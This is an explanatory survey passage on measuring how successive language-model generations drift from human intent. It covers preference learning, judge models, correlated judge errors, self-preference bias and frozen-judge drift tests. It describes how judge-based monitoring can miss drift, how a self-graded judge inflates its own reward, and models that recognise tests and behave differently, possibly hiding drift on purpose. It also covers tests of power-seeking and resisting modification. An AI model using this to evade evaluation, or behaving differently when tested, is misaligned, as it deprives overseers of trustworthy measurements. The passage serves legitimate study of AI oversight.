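# Measuring drift from human intent across successive model generations

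## Model generations, judges and what drift from human intent means

Developers release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in series. They now train many successors partly on text that earlier models wrote, selected or scored. Each model in such a series is a generation. Drift from human intent is a lasting change, over several generations, in the gap between how the models behave and what people want from them.

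A model generation may depart from what people want by too little for anyone to notice. If the next generation learns from its output, the departure can carry over and grow. Human raters could check every generation, but they are slow and expensive, so developers usually use another language model as the judge, and they replace that model from time to time too. Measuring drift therefore requires knowing how preferences enter training and whose preferences they are.

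### Learning from preferences

After pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, a language model can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the best-known form of post-training into three steps. First, developers teach the model to follow instructions. Second, they ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same question and train a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that gives each answer a single score. Third, they sample new answers from the assistant, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

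The scores get their meaning from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer i has the score rᵢ and answer j the score rⱼ, then

P(people prefer i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 0.1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time, and a gap of 1 predicts 73%. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

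A judge does similar work but may need no training of its own. It is a language model that developers prompt to compare or score model outputs. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt in which the judge must compare two answers impartially on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, avoid favouring the longer one, and give a verdict of A, B or tie. Judges are attractive because they cost less than human raters. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and that of one machine verdict at under a cent.

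He also offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while machine preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. This matters for drift because random errors cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but a consistent bias remains however many comparisons a developer collects. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a panel of human raters.

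In practice, one model can be both a judge and a reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a family of Nvidia models, describes a reward model made by further training a large Qwen model on preference data. This reward model is also a judge, because it writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores and ranks them.

### From one generation to the next

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes a typical way to make preference data without human labellers. A model writes two replies to the same conversation, with only the random seed changed. A judge, here the open model Qwen-3-32B, compares them, and the winner and loser become one training example. Repeating this over many conversations produced about 105,000 examples for general helpfulness and 110,000 for summarisation. A developer can create successive model generations by training a new model on such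 pairs, having it write the next batch, and repeating the process.

Models can be combined as writers and judges in many ways. *Thomson* (2026) describes a pool of models that write answers and a judge that ranks them. No writer may come from the judge's own model family, because judges tend to favour text like their own. Anthropic's practice is closer to a closed loop. In January 2026 it said that Claude itself constructs several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, and that all of these can be used to train future versions of Claude.

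Outsiders can't easily tell what share of a commercial model's preference data comes from its predecessors. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose developers build written scoring criteria into training, and notes that these developers often document the practice only partly.

### Why repeated selection adds up

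*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that picking the better of several outputs and retraining on the picks amounts, over many rounds, to optimising the model for whatever the picker prefers. The paper starts from image generators. A Midjourney user gets four pictures for a prompt and enlarges one. A public dataset collected these enlarged pictures, and later models can learn from it.

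Their model of the loop has three moves. The current generation produces K candidates. The picker chooses one, with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward in the picker's eyes; for two candidates this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The next generation then trains on the chosen outputs alone. If it fits them perfectly, its probability of producing an output x equals the old probability times a factor that depends on how x fares against K − 1 random rivals. As K grows, the rivals' total settles down to its average, and the factor becomes simple:

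new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over the old model's outputs)

The division only makes the probabilities sum to one. The exact statement holds in the limit of infinitely many candidates, if the model can represent any distribution and is trained only on the picks, and if the average in the denominator is finite. If the reward also stays the same from round to round, t rounds multiply an output's probability by exp(t × r(x)) before the rescaling. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution solves a standard problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a developer maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty's weight is 1/t after t rounds, so it weakens with each round. This happens even if nobody in the loop has written down a reward or knows that there is one.

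A toy case shows how this affects a small error. Suppose a model gives two types of answer, A and B, equally often. People rate B 0.1 lower than A. The judge over-rates B by 0.2, perhaps because B sounds more confident, so it scores B 0.1 higher than A. With many candidates per question, each round multiplies the odds of B by e^0.1, or about 1.105. The last column shows what would happen if people picked the answers instead.

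| Rounds | Share of B, judge picks from many | Share of B, judge picks from two | Share of B, people pick from many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 51.2% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 62.3% | 26.9% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 81.9% | 4.7% |

After one round the shift is 2.5 percentage points, which a small human check would miss. After ten rounds, almost three in four answers are of the type people like less. Over those ten rounds, the average score from the judge rises from 0.05 to 0.073 (taking A as zero) while the average score from people falls from −0.05 to −0.073, so a chart of the judge's scores would show steady progress.

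With two candidates, the drift is about half as fast. Ferbach and colleagues note that a small K slows drift because no output can become more than K times as likely in one round. The toy case also assumes a hesitant judge, and a more decisive one would speed up the drift. A judge that always chose B over A would take B from 50% to 75% in one round, even with two candidates. Real pipelines can be closer to this extreme than the toy case is. *Human or Synthetic?* reports labelling each pair by the majority of 32 votes from its judge. With that method, a judge that favours B in 52.5% of single votes would pick B in about 63% of the mixed pairs that do not end in a tie.

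Fresh data from outside the loop limits drift. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of a reference distribution, such as human-made data, as long as the share of picked outputs in each round's training data stays below 1/K. Drift may also stop under looser conditions. In the toy case with many candidates, replacing half of each round's training data with human-made answers, evenly split between A and B, stops B's share at about 52.5%. The guarantee limits only the distance from the reference data, so its value depends on how well that data reflects human intent.

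The experiments behind the theory used toy distributions and small images, not text. In one, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images a round and kept 2,500, using an image classifier's confidence as the reward. Although this reward didn't specify any class of object, some classes crowded out others over ten rounds. The classes stayed roughly balanced when two thirds of the training data was real. The mechanism is general enough that we should expect something similar in language models, but the rates above are calculated, and nobody has measured them there. Developers also train on other companies' outputs, which a single chain of models leaves out. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reports image experiments in which two models learned from each other's selected outputs. Stronger selection for one model raised its reward and lowered the other's.

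### Whose intent, and when

The toy case assumed that "people rate B 0.1 lower", but a real measurement has to specify which people. One alternative is to treat intent as a written statement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors, sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model's values and behaviour. Such a document can steer training, but someone has to apply it to judge a particular answer. If a language model does this, the measurement again depends on a model's judgement.

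To measure drift, human intent has to be defined more narrowly, as the verdict that stated people give on a model's behaviour under stated conditions and at a stated time. The conditions include the raters' instructions and what they can see and check. A rater who prefers an answer with a confident citation after thirty seconds may find, given ten minutes, that the citation does not exist. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports judgements of argument quality from 288 paid participants recruited through the platform Prolific. The human labels in *Human or Synthetic?* come from two of its authors, who each labelled the same 50 comparisons per task with the same instructions as the judge. Both are human verdicts, but there is no reason to expect them to agree.

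With this definition, another team can ask similar people the same question under the same conditions and see whether the gap has changed. The raters' verdict may still be wrong, and they speak only for themselves.

That gap can change because the model, the judge or the people change. In the toy case only the model changes. The judge makes the same error of 0.2 in every round, so by this definition it does not drift, but that constant error is enough to make the model drift from human intent.

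Developers replace judges with newer ones, but judges don't necessarily change in step with the models they score. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested two model families at successive stages of training, both as writers of stories and as judges of them. Training changed the writing far more reliably than it changed the judges' preference for predictable stories, which did not grow by as much as one percentage point in any trained judge. The study compared training stages of single models and tested only one preference, so it is weak evidence about how judges change over several generations.

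Users' preferences can change too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) extended Ferbach's loop so that users' preferences shift a little towards whatever the latest model produces. If one output starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' preferences, it ends up dominating both. Users would then be content with the model, and only a comparison with their earlier judgments could show how much their preferences had changed.

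### Three ways to compare verdicts

Most tests of drift compare two lists of verdicts. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which a judge and the human raters give the same verdict. This rate means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* the judge matched the majority of its human raters on 72.0% of items, while two individual raters agreed with each other on only 56.0%. Guessing between two options would score 50%. The 16-point gap doesn't show that the judge beat the humans, because a majority vote is a less noisy target than a single person's verdict.

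Rank correlation asks whether two raters put a list of models in the same order. Spearman's version, one of the measures in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), turns scores into ranks. When there are no ties it comes to

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If a judge and a human panel rank five models alike except for two neighbours that change places, ρ is 0.9.

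A high rank correlation can hide large changes in the ranks of individual judges. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 judges on conversations written by a language model. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, Opus rose from 11th to 3rd among the judges and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, while the other 19 stayed in almost the same order. If those 19 had kept exactly the same order, the rank correlation ρ between the two rankings would have been 0.94, which would mislead anyone using Opus or GPT-5.5 as a judge. Correlation also ignores severity, or how harshly a rater scores. A judge that scores every answer one point lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 or more with human scores, and only 27 of those also passed a stricter test of item-by-item agreement.

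The Bradley–Terry rating applies the formula for answers to whole models. Raters compare outputs from pairs of models, and a statistical fit finds the ratings that best explain the wins and losses. A model rated 1 point higher than another should win 73% of their comparisons. Public leaderboards rescale these ratings. Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes, multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings. This doesn't change the predicted win rates. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding the same amount to every model's rating doesn't change the predictions either. If every model in a series drifted from human intent by the same amount, their ratings would stay exactly the same.

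## Why a judge's scores cannot show that the judge has drifted

Bradley–Terry ratings cannot detect a drift that every model shares. A judge's average score gives each generation its own number, so a developer can plot the generations on one chart. But developers also replace their judges, so a change on the chart can come from the model, the judge or both. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes how a team alerted to falling scores may roll back a healthy product because someone else updated the judge.

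### One number, two unknowns

Write S₀(M₀) for the average score that the first judge gives to the first generation, and Sₖ(Mₖ) for the average score that generation k gets from the judge in use by then. The chart contains only these two numbers. Adding and subtracting a third, the score that the old judge would give to the new model, splits their difference into two parts:

Sₖ(Mₖ) − S₀(M₀) = [S₀(Mₖ) − S₀(M₀)] + [Sₖ(Mₖ) − S₀(Mₖ)]

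The first bracket is the model part, in which one judge scores two models. The second is the judge part, in which two judges score one model. If the reported score rises from 7.0 to 7.4, the model part could be +0.4 and the judge part zero, or the model part could be −0.3 and the judge part +0.7. Scoring more answers makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate the two parts.

Changing the judge can shift scores by a large amount. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same stored research proposals to successive versions of three open-weight judges, so only the change of judge could move the scores. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by a similar amount on a specially built set of 48 proposals, but by only 0.11 standard deviations on a wider pool, where chance could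 explain the difference. The Qwen result shows that newer judges are not always harsher, contrary to what many developers assume, so nobody can correct for a new judge by guessing the direction of its error.

A developer who still has the old judge can run it on the new model to get the missing number. This gives the model part as the old judge scores it, which may differ from how people would score it. In the earlier toy case with answers A and B, a fixed judge's scores rose while people's fell.

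### When model and judge move together

The chart fails completely when the model and the judge shift in the same way. Take every answer x that the old model might write, and let T(x) be a changed version with the same content in a more assertive tone. Suppose the new model writes T(x) exactly as often as the old model wrote x. Suppose also that the new judge gives each changed answer the score that the old judge gave the original:

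new judge's score for T(x) = old judge's score for x

The new judge's scores for the new model then have exactly the same distribution as the old judge's scores for the old model. Any statistic a developer computes from those scores, such as the average or the spread, will match its old value, and every comparison between two answers from the current generation will have the same outcome. The argument doesn't depend on people's opinion of T(x), so that opinion can fall by any amount.

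In a toy example, an answer's tone runs from 0 (constant hedging) to 10 (total certainty). Each rater, human or machine, has a preferred tone and takes 10 points off 100 for each step between that tone and the answer's. People always prefer 4.5. The first model writes at 5, and the first judge prefers 4. The model's tone and the judge's preference both rise by half a step with each generation.

| Generation | Tone of answers | Tone the current judge prefers | Reported score (current judge) | First judge's score | Judge part | People's score |
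|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 95 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 90 | 85 | +5 | 90 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 90 | 80 | +10 | 85 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 90 | 75 | +15 | 80 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 90 | 70 | +20 | 75 |

The score people give falls by 20 points while the reported score stays at 90. The scores from the first judge, kept frozen, also fall by 20 points. That judge scores every generation 5 points lower than people do, but this constant error cancels when we subtract one generation's score from another's.

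The frozen judge works here partly by luck. If the first judge had preferred a tone of 6 instead of 4, it would have scored the five generations 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, while people's scores fell exactly as before. The next section covers the conditions under which a fixed judge's bias cancels.

Keeping every judge doesn't solve the problem either. In the table, the first judge scores generation 4 twenty points below generation 0, while the last judge, which prefers a tone of 6, gives both generations 90. A developer with both judges and no human scores would have two consistent accounts of the same history, one showing a steep decline and the other no change.

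Exact symmetry is an extreme case, but a judge that drifts more slowly than the model still hides part of the model's drift. If the judge in the table moved half as fast as the model, the chart would show half of the fall. The tests in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* showed that models and judges don't always move together, but a plausible mechanism could make them do so. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluator drift among six risks of self-improving systems and warns that revising an evaluator on outputs it selected earlier may reinforce its blind spots.

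An experiment by Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, comes close to a closed loop of this kind. They trained a judge without human labels by having a copy of it grade its reasoning, and updated the copy at every training step. At first, both the judge and the copy gave yes/no verdicts. The reward from the copy rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but the judge's accuracy on human-verified labels rose only from 0.729 to 0.730. Training had made the judge more likely to say "yes", and therefore also the copy that was grading it.

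When the copy instead gave a score from 0 to 4, its reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656, and accuracy also rose, from 0.724 to 0.787. The two reward curves look much alike, so only the check against 100 human-verified prompts distinguishes real improvement from inflation. *J-Zero* (2026) also reports a judge that improved while adapting to the model it was scoring, with accuracy on hard comparisons rising from 85.1% to 89.9%. A judge in such a loop therefore need not get worse, but this evidence also comes from benchmarks with known answers, not from the judge's own scores.

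### Asking the same judge again

A developer might ask the judge whether its standards have changed, or have it score the same answers twice. Both tests rely on the judge's own standard for what people want, which may have drifted. A judge that has drifted can still apply its new standard very consistently.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. Two judges in commercial use scored above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts, yet had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on edited answers, where only some of the edits changed the quality being judged. The steadiest judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when that quality stayed the same, but only 0.319 for changing their verdict when they should.

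Some tests do catch errors without outside labels. If a judge prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, at least one verdict is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges they tested, reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order. But passing such a test is weak evidence that a judge has not drifted. Every judge in the toy table would pass, because an answer's tone doesn't depend on the order.

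Taking several votes from one judge has the same weakness. The error correlation between votes is 0 if one vote's mistakes have no bearing on another's and 1 if the votes always go wrong on the same questions. Yang and colleagues drew repeated votes from single judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead. The error correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 within juries made up of one Qwen3 model, and between 0.664 and 0.706 within MiniMax juries. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

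Those three figures need careful reading, because a judge that is right less than half the time shouldn't gain from a majority vote. If its five votes had been independent, its accuracy would have dropped to about 43%, but it barely moved because the votes were nearly identical. A broader check on LLMBar in the same study is more persuasive. A formula that assumed independent votes missed the juries' accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while one that included the error correlation missed by 0.8.

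### Judges from different developers

A jury of different models ought to do better, since different companies train them. The usual way to measure how much better is to convert the jury into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large n is.

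*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similar panels of people also share some mistakes, but Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

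Newer models still seem to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each model chose correctly 91–93% of the time. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

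Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between strong judges barely changed after adjusting for question difficulty, as measured by a group of weaker open-weight judges. This suggests that the correlation isn't just a result of stronger models having the same hard questions left to get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had found a similar pattern in an earlier generation. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate pairs agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made the two models.

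Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors somewhat more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the error correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, and a jury of eleven that combined both types was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. However, its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges without the others. Juries can still be useful when their members' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge.

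If every judge's scores shift by a common amount plus an amount of its own, averaging over a large jury cancels the individual amounts but leaves the common one, so a jury can miss drift that its judges share. These studies are only indirect evidence of that, because they all measured shared errors at one point in time, not shared changes from one version to the next. They do show that a jury's judges are much less independent than the number of companies behind them suggests.

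### Judges that favour related models

Judges tend to over-rate text from their own model family, and in a generational series the judge often belongs to the same family as the model it scores. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, which holds the quality of the answer fixed. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. The main test hid the models' names, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly, so judges seem to respond to something in the text itself.

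The simpler measure is how much higher a judge scores itself than it scores others. This confuses bias with quality, because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing each judge with outside reference judgments. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested the simple measure on four open-weight families. The measure made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, but it had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers.

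Another comparison held the family being judged fixed and changed the judge. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's text, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. That text always came from a model of a different size, never from the judge, so leaving the judge off the leaderboard, as some leaderboards do, doesn't remove the problem. Familiar wording may explain much of the bias. Each word-piece of a same-family model's text was on average about twice as predictable to the judge, and including predictability in the analysis reduced the family effect by 61%.

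A judge and the model it scores can also be related through training data, as successive generations are. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favoured student models trained on synthetic data. The bias score was 19.3% when the model that wrote the data descended from the judge, 8.9% when the two were only from the same series and 2.8% when they came from different series. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

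A change of judge can move the chart even when the quality of the answers hasn't changed, because judges from different generations probably don't favour their own generation by the same amount. Ansari and colleagues found that the bias differed even within one family, at 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra. If the bias were the same for every generation's judge, it would raise every point on the chart equally and leave the trend unchanged.

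*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends using a different judge for final reporting from the one that guided training. A second judge can expose biases that only the first has, but not biases they share. The survey also suggests checking a sample with human reviewers.

### What a disagreement between judges proves

Disagreement between judges does put a lower bound on their combined error. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two answers, and every pair has a right choice. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one judge is wrong on 10% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes a general alarm based on this logic. It checks every possible tally of correct answers and goes off if none would let all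 the judges meet a required accuracy. The alarm can't identify the faulty judge, and judges that agree may all be wrong.

Metrologists faced the same difficulty with the kilogram. From 1889 to 2019 it was defined as the mass of the International Prototype Kilogram, a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris. Comparisons around 1990 showed that the prototype's official copies had, on average, gained about 50 micrograms relative to it over a century. Metrologists couldn't tell from the weighings whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter. They eventually redefined the unit by fixing the value of the Planck constant, which doesn't depend on any physical object.

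When an old judge and a new one disagree, we can't assume the new one is more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four successive MiniMax releases as judges on four labelled datasets and found no reliable improvement from any release to the next.

On the stored proposals that Zhang and Yang used, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the wider pool the same score, a failure that was obvious from the scores alone. Qwen 3.6 was harder to assess because it was more lenient than its predecessor, which could have meant that it was missing flaws. Human reviewers had already identified the flaws, so it was possible to check whether Qwen 3.6 still scored flawed proposals lower than sound ones. It did, and the gap had widened from its predecessor's 1.88 standard deviations to 3.17, though this comparison covers only 24 proposals.

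## Testing each generation with the same questions and the same judge

If a developer uses one judge throughout, no part of a change in score comes from switching judges. The simplest test for drift therefore changes only the model. On a recorded date, the developer freezes a set of questions, the wording of the judge's prompt, the sampling settings and the judge itself. Each generation then answers every question several times, because a model's answers vary between attempts. The judge scores the answers without being told which generation wrote them, and the developer compares each generation's scores with generation 0's, question by question.

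Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used this procedure on copies of Llama and Qwen models saved during post-training, rather than on successive generations. Each copy answered the same 550 questions on 11 contested topics, five times each, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. Because only the model changed between tests, they could tell when in training its stances shifted. When they trained a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and that probability was already near its peak after 9% of the training steps.

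A judge that runs on another company's servers may change without notice. Only OpenAI can freeze GPT-4o, for example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An open-weight judge stored on the developer's own disks avoids this problem, but results can also vary with hardware. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers, so it is safer to run the old and new generations side by side. The questions should also stay private, or later generations may be trained on them.

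### When the judge's bias cancels

Let H(x) be the score that people would give an answer x, and b(x) the judge's error on that answer, so that the judge's score is H(x) + b(x). Averaging over each generation's answers and subtracting gives

change in the judge's score = [Hₖ − H₀] + [Bₖ − B₀]

where Hₖ is people's average score for generation k and Bₖ is the judge's average error on that generation's answers. The first bracket is the drift, and the test measures it correctly only if the second bracket is zero.

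A constant error, like the first judge's in the earlier toy table, meets this condition. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), compared two judges on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 5 scored answers about 0.36 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but both ranked the model variants in the same order.

A judge's error that depends on the answer doesn't cancel between generations if the answers change. Suppose a judge scores confident answers 0.5 higher than people do. If the share of confident answers rises from 20% to 60%, the judge's average error rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so its average score would stay flat even if people's average score fell by 0.2. The toy judge that preferred a tone of 6 missed the 20-point fall in people's scores because its error grew by the same amount.

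Real judges make errors of this type. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) lists documented biases towards longer answers, certain formats and the judge's own writing, and successive generations often differ in length and format. The worst judge to freeze is the one that selected the training data, because selection pushes each generation towards whatever that judge over-rates.

In the extreme case, the judge misses a problem entirely. If it never checks whether citations exist, a new generation that invents twice as many citations gets the same score as before. The judge's error grows by exactly as much as people's ratings fall, so the frozen test shows no change, however many questions it contains.

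### Null tests and known doses

A flat line on the chart could also come from a test too noisy to detect the change. Kaplan's drift paper addresses this by requiring the test to read zero when nothing has changed and to respond to changes of known size.

He tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Thirty questions covered self-interest, testing whether the model declines options that would give it more resources or influence than its task needs. Another thirty tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 were plainly harmful requests from a public benchmark. Each question in the first two sets came in six wordings. A larger Llama model labelled every reply as aligned or not. Each comparison paired the two models' answers to the same question. The statistical analysis treated the six wordings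 as one question because answers to them tend to be correlated.

For the null test, every model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two samples. The two typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. A null test shows how noisy the readings are, but it can't show that the judge is right. Two samples from one model contain the same mix of answers, so the second bracket in the formula is zero for any judge, even one that prefers the worst answers.

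The null test did help identify the sources of noise. The judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for most of the rest, so more questions would improve precision much more than a better judge would. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change the test would detect 80% of the time, or 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

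For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He measured drift against a copy trained only on the correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself, which can be large. With reasoning off, the Qwen copy trained on correct answers had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's.

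The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful data until it made up 90% of the training set, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan also measured the model's internal activations along a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75% harmful data, activations along that direction had moved 71% of the way to their value at 100%, so training had changed the model even though reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers.

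In a separate run with 75% harmful data, just the first 256 tokens (word-pieces) of reasoning cut the drift from 21 points to 5. The model reasoned its way to a bad conclusion and then wrote a good answer in fewer than 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect again. He did not test the first explanation by retraining the model on examples with reasoning.

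When the test finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift it could have missed. For Qwen at 75% harmful data with reasoning on, the bound was ±3 points. The bound is correct for this configuration, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. A developer comparing generations needs to test both settings, particularly if the default amount of reasoning changes between releases, because that change alone could hide a drift or look like one.

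Averaging over topics can also hide drift. In a preliminary run on seven types of behaviour, the model trained only on harmful answers had a 2.6-point drop in its overall score, well within the noise, but a drop of about 18 points in its self-interest score.

### Whether the judge must be more capable than the model

Developers often have to test a new model with an older and weaker judge. Kaplan argues that this matters little for drift, because the test measures whether behaviour has changed, not how good it is. The judge has to understand the subject well enough to rate an answer, but its biases and blind spots cancel as long as they are the same before and after the change.

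Kaplan cites the null test as direct evidence, but that test holds the model fixed, and an error that depends on the answer matters only when the model changes. The known doses are better evidence, since they show that the judge detects at least one real kind of harm. They are weaker evidence about human intent, because Kaplan himself decided which answers counted as aligned, and the check on the judge's labels used his own verdicts on 20 replies and an AI assistant's on 60. The judge matched those verdicts on 96% of the replies that took a clear position.

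Kaplan concedes two limits. No test can detect a change that lies wholly in the judge's blind spots or in behaviour that no question touches. More seriously, a model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it will mislead any judge, however capable. Two judges thought his questions did look like tests, giving them an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user.

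Kaplan found no sign that models recognizing a test affected his results. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others. Qwen mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, when each question followed 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt, and its answers did not drift in that condition. These were small models whose drift came from ordinary fine-tuning, and Kaplan notes that he did not test a model that hides drift on purpose. He suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and reading the model's internal state as defences.

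Test recognition is a particular problem when comparing successive generations. Kaplan cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests. If later generations recognise the frozen questions more often, some of their apparent improvement may be limited to how they behave during tests. He also mentions a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

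### Human raters on a fixed set of attacks

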